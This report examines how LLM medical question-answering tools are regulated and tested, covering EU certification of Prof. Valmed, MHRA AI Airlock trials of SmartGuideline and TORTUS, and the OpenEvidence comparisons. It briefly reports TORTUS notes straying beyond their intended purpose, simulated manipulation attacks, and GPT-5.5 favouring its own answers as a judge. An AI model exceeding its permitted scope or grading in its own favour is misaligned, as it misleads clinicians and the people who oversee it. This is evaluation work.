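European law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, divides devices into four classes by intended purpose and risk: I (low), IIa, IIb and III (high). Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The planner is arguably in class III because too much apixaban can cause fatal bleeding, but its class depends heavily on the use the manufacturer claims for it.

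For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before the manufacturer can add the CE mark and sell it. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains that AI devices in these classes also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

The manufacturer must prepare a clinical evaluation, which gathers evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. This evidence can come from the manufacturer's own studies, published research or data on an equivalent device. The regulation normally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, so a class IIb planner can get a certificate without a trial. After launch, the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data, report serious incidents and, for class IIb, update a safety report at least once a year. These duties are the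 clearest difference from the US exemption, under which a company can stop measuring performance once it has made a sale.

European certification has been slow. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that notified bodies had too little capacity and many manufacturers were unprepared, creating a risk of device shortages. The EU has therefore given older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their class. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision to simplify the regulation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

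### What Prof. Valmed's certificate established

In April 2025, Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-based system, became the first language-model product to gain European class IIb certification. Doctors type a question about diagnosis or treatment, and the system searches a curated medical library and answers with references. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* lists ventilators and infusion pumps as typical products in the same class. In the US, a similar system for professionals might well not count as a medical device.

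Certification means that a notified body audited the manufacturer and judged that its technical documentation met the legal requirements. It also commits the manufacturer to a stated purpose. *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, an article by the competitor iatroX, notes that Prof. Valmed's manufacturer warns doctors in the instructions for use that the answers draw on a limited set of guidelines and should not be the sole basis for a decision.

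A hospital cannot learn from the certificate how often the answers are right. VDE's press release announcing the certificate, *Medical co-pilot* (2025), refers to "rigorous testing" but gives no results. VDE was hardly neutral, since it advised on the certification and co-founded the organisation that developed the software. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, report that neither the methods nor the results of the certification tests were public.

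Kirschner and colleagues ran their own test of Prof. Valmed in June 2025, with 130 questions based on US neurology guidelines. They rated its answers correct for 76.2% of the questions, inaccurate for 14.6% and wrong for 6.9%. It declined to answer the other three, which were all about diagnosing brain death. It did significantly better than 8 of 16 other systems or configurations and significantly worse than one, a reasoning model that searched only two neurology websites. The questions had already been published, so Prof. Valmed's model may have been trained on them. The "wrong" category also included both dangerous answers and very incomplete ones, so the test doesn't show how many answers could have hurt someone.

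Kremer and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, which is certified, and two uncertified systems, ChatGPT-5 Thinking and OpenEvidence, on 60 written cases, mostly of rare rheumatic diseases. Prof. Valmed's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis in 14 cases, compared with 16 for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 21 for OpenEvidence. With so few cases, no difference between any two systems was statistically significant. It is more concerning that Prof. Valmed's references often seemed unrelated to the question, whereas OpenEvidence's were consistently relevant. A doctor needs a supporting passage to check an answer, and certification had not ensured that Prof. Valmed would supply one.

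Certification can also slow improvements to a product, because a significant change to the model may require a new assessment. Kirschner and colleagues warn that certified systems could fall behind. A stable version is easier to test, though, since a hospital's results remain valid until the product changes.

Hospitals' use of Prof. Valmed is also changing. According to iatroX, the company's terms of use stated that the system did not generate patient-specific recommendations. In August 2026, T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026) described a version that works inside hospital and practice software and bases its recommendations on the patient's age, history and records. Both independent tests supplied the relevant facts in their questions and cases, so they did not test how well the system finds those facts in a record. A hospital should ask whether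 the certificate covers this use and what evidence the notified body saw for it.

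## SmartGuideline: a UK regulator's test of answers drawn from national guidelines

Prof. Valmed's certification produced no public record of how often its answers were right. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has published such figures for a similar system called SmartGuideline. Its maker, AutoMedica, tested it in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with developers of medical AI, and found no hallucinations in 436 answers.

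### The AI Airlock

The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products alongside a regulator to find where the rules are unclear or incomplete. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It received about 40 applications, and four developers completed it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Each worked on a different problem in regulating AI, and AutoMedica's was that language models hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question. Completing the pilot does not mean the MHRA has approved a product. The programme's reports are not formal guidance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

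SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment by searching NICE guidelines and summaries, patient leaflets and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines. It cites its sources and is designed to decline to answer when it cannot find the information. Its task is narrower than a treatment planner's because it works from the doctor's question and does not search the patient's record.

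### What AutoMedica found

In February 2025, UK doctors asked either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o questions based on NICE guidance or the formulary, without knowing which system they were using. Human reviewers checked every answer for hallucinations. They also counted non-responses, which the MHRA calls omissions. A non-response was either no answer or an incorrect statement that the system lacked the information.

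AutoMedica tested an early version of SmartGuideline and then an improved one.

| System | Tests | Hallucinations | Non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with the early version | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, later version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with the later version | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The figure of 413 may be a mistake. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which covers the same early results, gives 333 tests of SmartGuideline and 80 of GPT-4o. These add up to 413, so the later report may have used the total for both systems as the figure for SmartGuideline. If 333 is correct, the early version failed to respond in 10.5% of tests.

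The early version had strict rules against hallucination, which made it fail on slightly unfamiliar wording. It also searched only NICE guidelines, although many questions were about drugs. Adding formulary data improved it considerably. In the second round, the difference in non-responses between the two systems could easily be due to chance, but the difference in hallucinations could not.

AutoMedica classed 7 of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations as factual errors, 8 as citing the wrong guideline and 12 as correct information that did not match the source material, with some answers in more than one group. So only 7 of the 436 answers, or 1.6%, contained an identified factual error. SmartGuideline still did better, but a measure that penalises correct statements for not matching the source favours the system with access to the source.

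### What zero errors in 436 answers can prove

A system that hallucinates occasionally may get through a short test without doing so. Suppose it hallucinates in a share p of its answers, each independently of the others. The chance of seeing no hallucinations in n answers is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

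p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 436 answers it gives 0.69%, or about one hallucination in 145. If doctors in a region asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions a day, the test result would be compatible with about seven hallucinations a day.

AutoMedica sized the test to compare the two systems. It expected no hallucinations from SmartGuideline and about 5% from GPT-4o, and calculated that it needed at least 203 answers from each. That is enough to show that SmartGuideline hallucinates less than GPT-4o, but showing that it hallucinates in fewer than one answer in 1,000 would take about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations. A single hallucination among those 3,000 would raise the upper bound on its hallucination rate to about 0.16%.

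The company can't add the early version's answers to the total, because it has since changed the software. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers spotted every hallucination. If they caught only 80%, the upper bound would rise to 0.86%. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that even experienced reviewers might miss some. The MHRA recommends that its future guidance stress the need for monitoring after launch, because hallucinations may be too rare to show up in testing beforehand.

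### Where the questions came from

The upper bound applies only to questions like those in the test. AutoMedica's questions came from the same guidance that SmartGuideline searches, so most presumably had an answer there. Doctors also ask about things that no guideline covers, and the safe response to those questions is to decline. The published results do not show how often SmartGuideline correctly declined.

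Questions written from a guideline may also share its wording, which makes the search easier. SmartGuideline did well when asked for "signs that indicate need for referral for venous leg ulcer disease", but gave no response when asked for the "referral criteria" for the same disease. Most doctors would consider these the same question. A better test would word each question in several ways, including the short, untidy ways busy doctors type, and count how often the answer changes.

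AutoMedica and the MHRA planned the test together, but AutoMedica supplied the test environment and the data. The MHRA's team did not see the datasets or review the technical files, some of which did not yet exist for the products in the pilot. The MHRA considered this appropriate because the Airlock was meant to expose problems in regulation rather than decide whether a product met the rules. That is reasonable, but a hospital should treat the results as a developer's study of its own product. Garg and colleagues found that decision support succeeds far more often in trials run by its developers.

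### The risk scores of 2 and 9

The pilot report also converts the results into risk scores, using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Each risk score is the likelihood of a problem multiplied by its severity. GPT-4o's hallucinations were rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a risk score of 9, or high risk. SmartGuideline's non-responses were rated 2 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and its hallucinations were rated 1 for both. To combine the two problems, the analysts took the higher likelihood and the higher severity, so SmartGuideline's risk score was 2 × 1 = 2, or low risk.

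Hallucination was given the lowest severity rating for SmartGuideline because none occurred. But severity should measure how much harm a hallucination would do if it happened, and an invented dose is equally dangerous whichever system produces it. With the same severity rating as GPT-4o, SmartGuideline's combined score for hallucination would have been 2 × 3 = 6.

The score also depends on treating a non-response as harmless because, according to the report, a doctor who gets no answer has nothing to act on. This makes sense if the doctor notices the failure and opens the guideline. But a doctor who asks when to refer a patient and is wrongly told there is no information may conclude that NICE has no criteria, and so not refer the patient. Some participants in the MHRA workshop argued that missing information can be at least as harmful as a hallucination, especially when clinicians do not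 know it is missing.

Neither the hallucination count nor the non-response count includes actions missing from an answer. If NICE gave four reasons for urgent referral and SmartGuideline listed three of them correctly, the answer would count as neither, even though a missing action can harm a patient as much as a wrong one. The rate of accurate answers might have captured such omissions, but the MHRA's report gives no figure for it, despite listing it as the main measure of efficacy.

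### The same question ten times

AutoMedica next asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each and used software to compare the 10,000 answers. The answers scored 0.58 on BLEU and 0.69 on ROUGE, which measure shared words and phrases on a scale where 1 means identical text. They scored 94% on BERT and 97% on SBERT, which measure similarity in meaning. The MHRA concluded that most of the variation was in phrasing rather than content.

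A doctor needs to know whether the recommendation changed, and these measures can miss that. "Give apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" and "Give apixaban 5 mg twice daily" differ by one number, so software may well rate them as very similar. An average also hides rare contradictions, since it would barely move if SmartGuideline contradicted itself on 30 of the 1,000 questions. It would be more useful to extract the drug, dose and next step from every answer and count the questions on which any of these differed.

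Asking a question repeatedly makes occasional errors easier to find. If a system gives a wrong dose 10% of the time, asking once has a 10% chance of revealing the error, and asking ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a system can give the same wrong answer all ten times, so consistency doesn't show that an answer is correct. Repeating identical questions would also have missed the problem with leg ulcers, which appeared only when the wording changed.

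### What the trainee doctors thought

In the last part of the test, 19 trainee general practitioners from Surrey tried SmartGuideline on real clinical questions. All of them thought its answers had at least moderate support from scientific and clinical consensus, and 83% found the explanations moderately or strongly adequate. However, 28% saw a potential for bias, although in discussion they mostly blamed the guidelines, which they felt did not always represent diverse populations. During development, staff at Imperial College London and its hospitals had said the tool would also need local hospital guidance to be truly useful.

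These ratings suggest that doctors would be willing to use SmartGuideline, but they do not show whether the trainees would have noticed a wrong answer. The MHRA notes that more experienced doctors may respond differently.

### Faithful answers that leave things out

Lewis and colleagues' research system for searching NICE guidelines provides some evidence on incomplete answers. For each of 70 questions prepared by hand, the ten passages it sent to the language model included the relevant guidance, so any failures on these questions arose when the model wrote the answer.

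Lewis and colleagues used another language model to measure faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the source text supports. Retrieval raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 34.8% to 99.5%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 59.6% to 99.3%. Claims lowered the score if the judging model found no support for them in the source, but they could still be true.

They also tested a stronger baseline, in which the model could search NICE's website. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.9% from memory, 88.3% with this search, and 99.1% with the full retrieval system, so ordinary web search accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement. Comparing a product only with a model working from memory, as AutoMedica seems to have done, therefore overstates the value of the product's own retrieval method.

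Seven NHS clinicians then rated the answers to the same 70 questions. On average, each judged 3.0 of o4-mini's answers unsafe, compared with 1.0 of GPT-4.1's, although o4-mini had the slightly higher faithfulness score. Most of the unsafe answers left out key details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness scores don't measure omissions because they cover only the claims an answer makes, so an answer with just one of the ten sentences a doctor needs would score 100% if that sentence were correct.

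The rates of unsafe answers, 1.4% and 4.3%, are both higher than the 0.69% upper bound on SmartGuideline's hallucination rate. SmartGuideline may leave out less, but nobody can tell without a count of incomplete answers. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether their system declined questions that the guidelines could not answer, and none of their 70 questions required more than one guideline.

### How reliable are automated fact-checkers?

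Checking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, and by the rule of three a convincing test may need thousands, so developers often use a language model as the checker. Lewis and colleagues found that their checker made mistakes. For example, it marked down a correct answer about thyroid tests because it misread the guideline's layout and took an instruction for adults to apply only to children and young people.

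Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 160 questions on four European heart guidelines, most about realistic patients, and had GPT-5.4 answer from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. When it flagged a claim as contradicting a passage, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search methods.

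The checker flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand.

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims |
|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 (47%) |
| Correct, and wrongly flagged | 235 (39%) |
| Correct according to another source | 50 (8%) |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 (6%) |

The checker reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were, and it also missed many real ones. The review identified 59 distinct hallucinations. A single run with any one search method caught only 36% to 41% of them, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures are probably too high, because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged.

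The researchers then gave 906 of the decisions to a second checker, GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 74.2%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 48%, so kappa is (0.742 − 0.479) / (1 − 0.479), or 0.505. This means the two checkers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Two-thirds of the sample were flagged claims, which are harder to judge. Among 300 claims that the first checker accepted, the second disputed only 11.

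Agreement between checkers was not proof either. Of the 235 claims that the first checker had wrongly flagged, the second also rejected 113.

A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the first checker had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, to look for errors it had missed. From this review, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The errors were small but could matter, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170. An average answer contained about seven accepted claims, so up to a fifth of answers could contain such an error (1 − 0.968⁷). The study's headline figure is much lower, at 1.7% of final answers with a genuine error, because it counts only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end.

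Automatic correction also introduced some errors. Of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 had appeared during rewriting. In some cases the checker had rejected a correct claim, and GPT-5.4 had changed it to a wrong one.

These results come from one small checker, one set of guidelines and one clinical reviewer, and a stronger checker might do better. Completeness may be even harder to check automatically. In another part of the AI Airlock pilot, Philips had two radiologists review a language model's scores for summaries of 70 X-ray and scan reports. They agreed with its accuracy scores 75% of the time, but with its completeness scores only 65%.

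An automated checker can still help reviewers decide where to look first. Of the claims that the second checker disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. But before a hospital relies on a checker's error rate, clinicians need to review samples of both the claims it flagged and the claims it accepted.

### When a product does more than its label

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and involved seven products. The most relevant to SmartGuideline is TORTUS, which uses a language model to write clinical notes from recorded consultations. In the UK too, the rules that apply to a product depend largely on its intended purpose. TORTUS's stated purpose is documentation, so the company registered it in the lowest class of medical device.

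A language model can go beyond its intended purpose without anyone changing the software, for example by adding a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of TORTUS's notes from real use showed signs of content outside its intended purpose without active safeguards, and 20% did with them. The MHRA concluded that manufacturers must keep a product within its intended purpose throughout its life, and recommended clearer guidance on how to demonstrate this. It also recommended that manufacturers support their claims with sample outputs and examples of how people use the product.

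Participants in a workshop described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* thought that disclaimers are not enough, and that what a product does and the risks it poses should decide whether it is a medical device. This matters for a tool like SmartGuideline. Its maker may intend it for looking up guidelines, but a doctor can ask it what dose of apixaban to give an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has atrial fibrillation. The answer would be advice for a particular patient, and a test with questions taken from guidelines would not show how safe that advice is.

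The second phase also showed that laboratory tests can be misleading. TORTUS had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the model into going beyond its purpose. It worked well in simulated attacks but made no significant difference in real use, where nobody tried to manipulate the model. Another safeguard, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both settings. The MHRA recommends that manufacturers design validation studies around real use and plan from the start how to monitor anything they cannot test before launch.

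It also advises against assuming that human review will remain a reliable safeguard. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check TORTUS's notes less carefully over time because the tool was so accurate, with a precision of 98.9%. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing each note and how much they edit it. Doctors using SmartGuideline might also become less careful. Even if its hallucination rate were at the upper bound of 0.69%, a doctor would have to check about 145 answers, on average, to find one hallucination.

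## OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI: use by clinicians and independent tests

While SmartGuideline's answers were being tested with 19 trainee doctors, OpenEvidence, a similar American product, was spreading much faster. It had 703,265 users in June 2026. UpToDate Expert AI offers a comparable service to subscribers of UpToDate, a long-established medical reference. In mid-2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose language models and reached opposite conclusions.

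### Where the answers come from

Both products take a typed question, search medical texts and write an answer with references. OpenEvidence's sources include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, according to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians*. A product review titled *OpenEvidence* describes how the company started with free material from US government agencies and later paid for journal licences. UpToDate Expert AI, launched in September 2025, answers from UpToDate's own articles, according to Vera Health, a competitor.

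These libraries probably lead to different failures. A search of thousands of journals can return a study that does not fit the question. A single edited reference should contain fewer such studies but will leave more questions unanswered.

Hospitals or individual doctors pay for UpToDate Expert AI, whereas OpenEvidence is free and a doctor can open it on a phone without asking anyone. Stanford Medicine (2026) observes that doctors are often bypassing the IT departments that would normally vet clinical software. If a hospital hasn't installed a tool, it can't run a silent trial of it. Regulators may not check the answers either, since a US product like this may well fall under the exemption for advice a clinician can review. OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU in spring 2026.

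### What clinicians ask

On 15 October 2026, Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. They analysed 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that the average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to almost 40.

The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations of medical AI have tested diagnosis or exam questions. They therefore provide the least evidence about treatment and management, the most common use.

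At this scale, even rare errors add up. Physicians asked roughly 64% of all the questions, so by June 2026 they were probably asking around 6 million treatment questions a month. If one in 1,000 answers to those questions were dangerously wrong, physicians would receive about 6,000 dangerous answers a month.

Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that help is most useful on such questions, but wrong answers are also hardest to recognise. This is a real concern for many doctors, though perhaps less so in emergency medicine, where the share was highest. That figure may partly reflect how the researchers assigned topics. Emergency doctors treat heart attacks and overdoses every day, so a question about either may be well within their competence even if it counts as cardiology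 or toxicology. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers.

The study did not measure whether the answers were right, whether doctors followed them or whether patients did better. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, according to Jeannot, which suggests that doctors find the product useful, but they would have little reason to stop using it over errors they had not noticed. Three of the authors worked for OpenEvidence and so were helping to describe their employer's product, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Neither connection is a strong reason to doubt the usage counts.

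### General-purpose models score higher

The comparison that favoured general-purpose models came out in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, tested both products against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Dennstädt describes the three stages in *Medicine*:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam
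- 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores written answers against criteria set by doctors
- 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT system in their daily work.

In the last stage, 12 US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

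| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Gemini answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, but Claude answered only three more, which could easily be chance. MedQA is also public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. A model that would get 85% of new questions right would score 91% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85) if it had memorised 40% of the exam, without being any better at medicine.

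OpenAI created HealthBench, and OpenAI's model came first on it by almost nine points. A panel of three AI models graded the answers. OpenEvidence complained that one of its answers had scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the journal's reviewers had also objected that the benchmark design, the scoring and the models shared a common origin. The researchers then added the third stage.

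That stage is the most informative, because the questions were real and physicians judged the answers. The general-purpose models scored 0.28 to 0.38 points higher than OpenEvidence. Safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but 100 questions are too few to compare the systems on rare dangers. In their comments, the physicians often noted that answers from OpenEvidence and Google omitted safety-relevant information.

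UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models, so its average score depends heavily on how refusals were scored. If each refusal got the lowest mark, its other 81 answers averaged 3.68, about as good as Gemini's, but if refusals were left out of the average, its answers were worse. A hospital would want to see the refusal rate and the quality of the other answers separately.

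### How the companies replied

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws", according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The alleged conflict was that the researchers had asked for access to OpenEvidence's software to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. The paper does recommend that hospitals develop their own language models, as TechTarget reports in *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, so the team's own plans are relevant when interpreting it. But those plans do not explain why 12 physicians who could not see the tools' names preferred the other tools' answers.

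UpToDate objected that the study used a small sample, could not be reproduced by others and had no rigorous clinical reference standard. These are fair criticisms. The researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not all 100. The physicians' ratings were also opinions, with no agreed correct answers to check them against.

### The opposite result

A few weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence. Two of the paper's authors, Patel and Jena, also worked on the *JAMA* study.

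| | *Nature Medicine* comparison | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of doctors' questions | NYU's GPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Judges | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose the better of two answers |
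| Preferred | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues measured the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, and the judges rated the two systems about equal in the rest.

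In each study, the kind of system that the questions came from performed best. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, and may have learned to word them to suit the tool they use. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

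That cannot be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 HealthBench questions and OpenEvidence still came first, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. In the earlier *Nature Medicine* comparison, OpenEvidence had scored more than 14 points below every general-purpose model on HealthBench. Some of the models had changed between the two studies, but so had the grading. The *Nature Medicine* comparison used AI models with a fixed list of criteria, while Feng and colleagues used doctors who relied on their own judgement. Three language models that repeated the doctors' comparisons usually picked the same winner but ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers.

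OpenEvidence was more involved in this study than a company normally is in an outside test. It sent out the survey, collected the data and paid the doctors, although no author worked for the company and the analysis was blinded. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style or grown used to it. But doctors without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 22.6 points for accuracy, compared with 33.8 among those with accounts.

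Doctors took a median of 127 seconds to read two long answers and rate them on five scales, which left little time to look anything up. A doctor who chooses quickly between two fluent answers can easily miss a wrong dose in one of them, and longer answers in this study tended to get higher accuracy ratings. MYCIN's judges, by contrast, wrote down their own treatment before rating anyone else's.

### Do the comparisons show whether retrieval helps?

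In the *Nature Medicine* study, the three systems built on search scored 3.17 to 3.27 on the doctors' questions, and the general-purpose models scored 3.52 to 3.62. Retrieval may not be the reason for the gap, because the products also differ in their underlying language models, which OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not disclose, in their instructions, and in how readily they refuse to answer. Google's AI Overview has to produce a free summary within seconds, so it probably runs on a smaller model than the full version of Gemini.

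OpenEvidence's published score of 3.24 doesn't show whether retrieval helped or hurt, and the two cases call for opposite remedies. If the underlying model would have scored 3.00 from memory, retrieval raised its score by 0.24, and the product lost only because Gemini is a much stronger model. If the model would have scored 3.40 from memory, retrieval lowered its score by 0.16.

To separate the library's effect from the model's, a tester has to ask one model the same questions with and without the library. Lewis and colleagues did this with NICE guidelines and found large gains in faithfulness, while Kim and colleagues found that a common retrieval design made GPT-4o less factual. A fuller test would also run a stronger model on OpenEvidence's library. If that combination beat both the stronger model alone and OpenEvidence as sold, it would be worth keeping the library and replacing the model.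 Only the companies can easily run this test, because outsiders cannot pair the library with a different model.

Feng and colleagues come a little closer to the question because they let all three general-purpose models search the web, so every system they compared could retrieve. OpenEvidence led on source quality by 38.8 points when judges saw only the text and by 59.3 points in the group that also saw the citations. This is reasonable evidence that doctors consider its sources more authoritative than those a web search finds. The researchers did not ask doctors whether each source supported the claim it was cited for. They did ask which answer was easier to verify, but doctors who rated the same pair agreed on this only slightly more than chance would predict.

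Neither study tested retrieval from a patient's record. Half the questions Feng and colleagues sampled included some patient information, but a doctor had chosen which details to type.

### A dangerous dose and research that did not apply

Pharmacists can test advice about medicines more strictly than by surveying preferences, because many of their questions have a correct answer. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined OpenEvidence's advice about medicines for a special issue of the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, reports that they found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing recommendations for a heart drug, and describes one dose as dangerously high. When asked about managing a miscarriage, OpenEvidence summarised research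 that did not apply.

The second mistake resembles Watson's tendency to cite studies that did not fit the patient. Evaluators counting hallucinations might miss it, since every statement could match its source.

Two examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. A larger test of doses would be fairly cheap. A pharmacist could write 300 questions whose answers are in current drug labels, concentrating on patients near a threshold, and mark the AI's responses right or wrong. By the rule of three, no errors in 300 would put the error rate for questions of that kind below about 1%. Doctors like Rodman use OpenEvidence for simple tasks, and the test would also show whether looking up a dose is one of them. A doctor who thinks a question is simple may be less inclined to check the answer. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools together with other resources.

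In the study *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including the US, Kenya and Oman, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of its answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but only 73% did well on comprehensiveness. The raters also wrote the study, and their 80 ratings provide little evidence about any one country. Answers for US clinicians fitted management guidelines better than answers for the others. Doctors in Copenhagen had complained of the same pattern with Watson.

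### A perfect exam score

On 8 September 2026, the day the Wisconsin school publicised its findings, OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model was the first system to score 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). In June, the company had attacked the *Nature Medicine* study for using MedQA, arguing that the questions were already in other models' training data. The same objection applies to Darwin unless the company can show that Darwin was not trained on them.

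Even a perfect score on unseen questions would be weak evidence that a tool gives good treatment advice. An exam question about the 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation might give her weight (58 kg) and creatinine (1.0 mg/dL) and ask which of four apixaban doses she needs. It would supply all the necessary information and include the correct dose among the options. A doctor in a clinic might type only "apixaban dose AF 82F creatinine 1.0", leaving out her weight. The safe response is to ask for it, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether the tool would ask.

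A test's format can also make a system look worse than it is. Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for the public, had to choose one option without asking questions, and underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. When OpenAI repeated the test and let the model answer freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the cases that had looked worrying. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but it shows how much a score can depend on whether the system may ask questions.

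An exam also doesn't test whether advice leaves out a necessary action. A candidate who picks the right drug gets full marks, but a treatment plan might also need a blood test in two weeks and a warning to stop taking ibuprofen. An exam doesn't check whether citations support the answer either. A poor score would still be useful, because a system that gets basic facts wrong is unlikely to give good advice. But once several systems score above 90%, their scores don't help a hospital much in choosing between them.

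### A randomised trial without published results

The most direct test so far of whether OpenEvidence improves doctors' decisions is a randomised trial registered as NCT07037940. Internal medicine physicians in New York and Boston worked through written cases with either OpenEvidence or GPT-4. The trial enrolled 41 participants and finished in December 2025, according to Tundra Space's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*. The entry, last updated in August 2026, contains no results.

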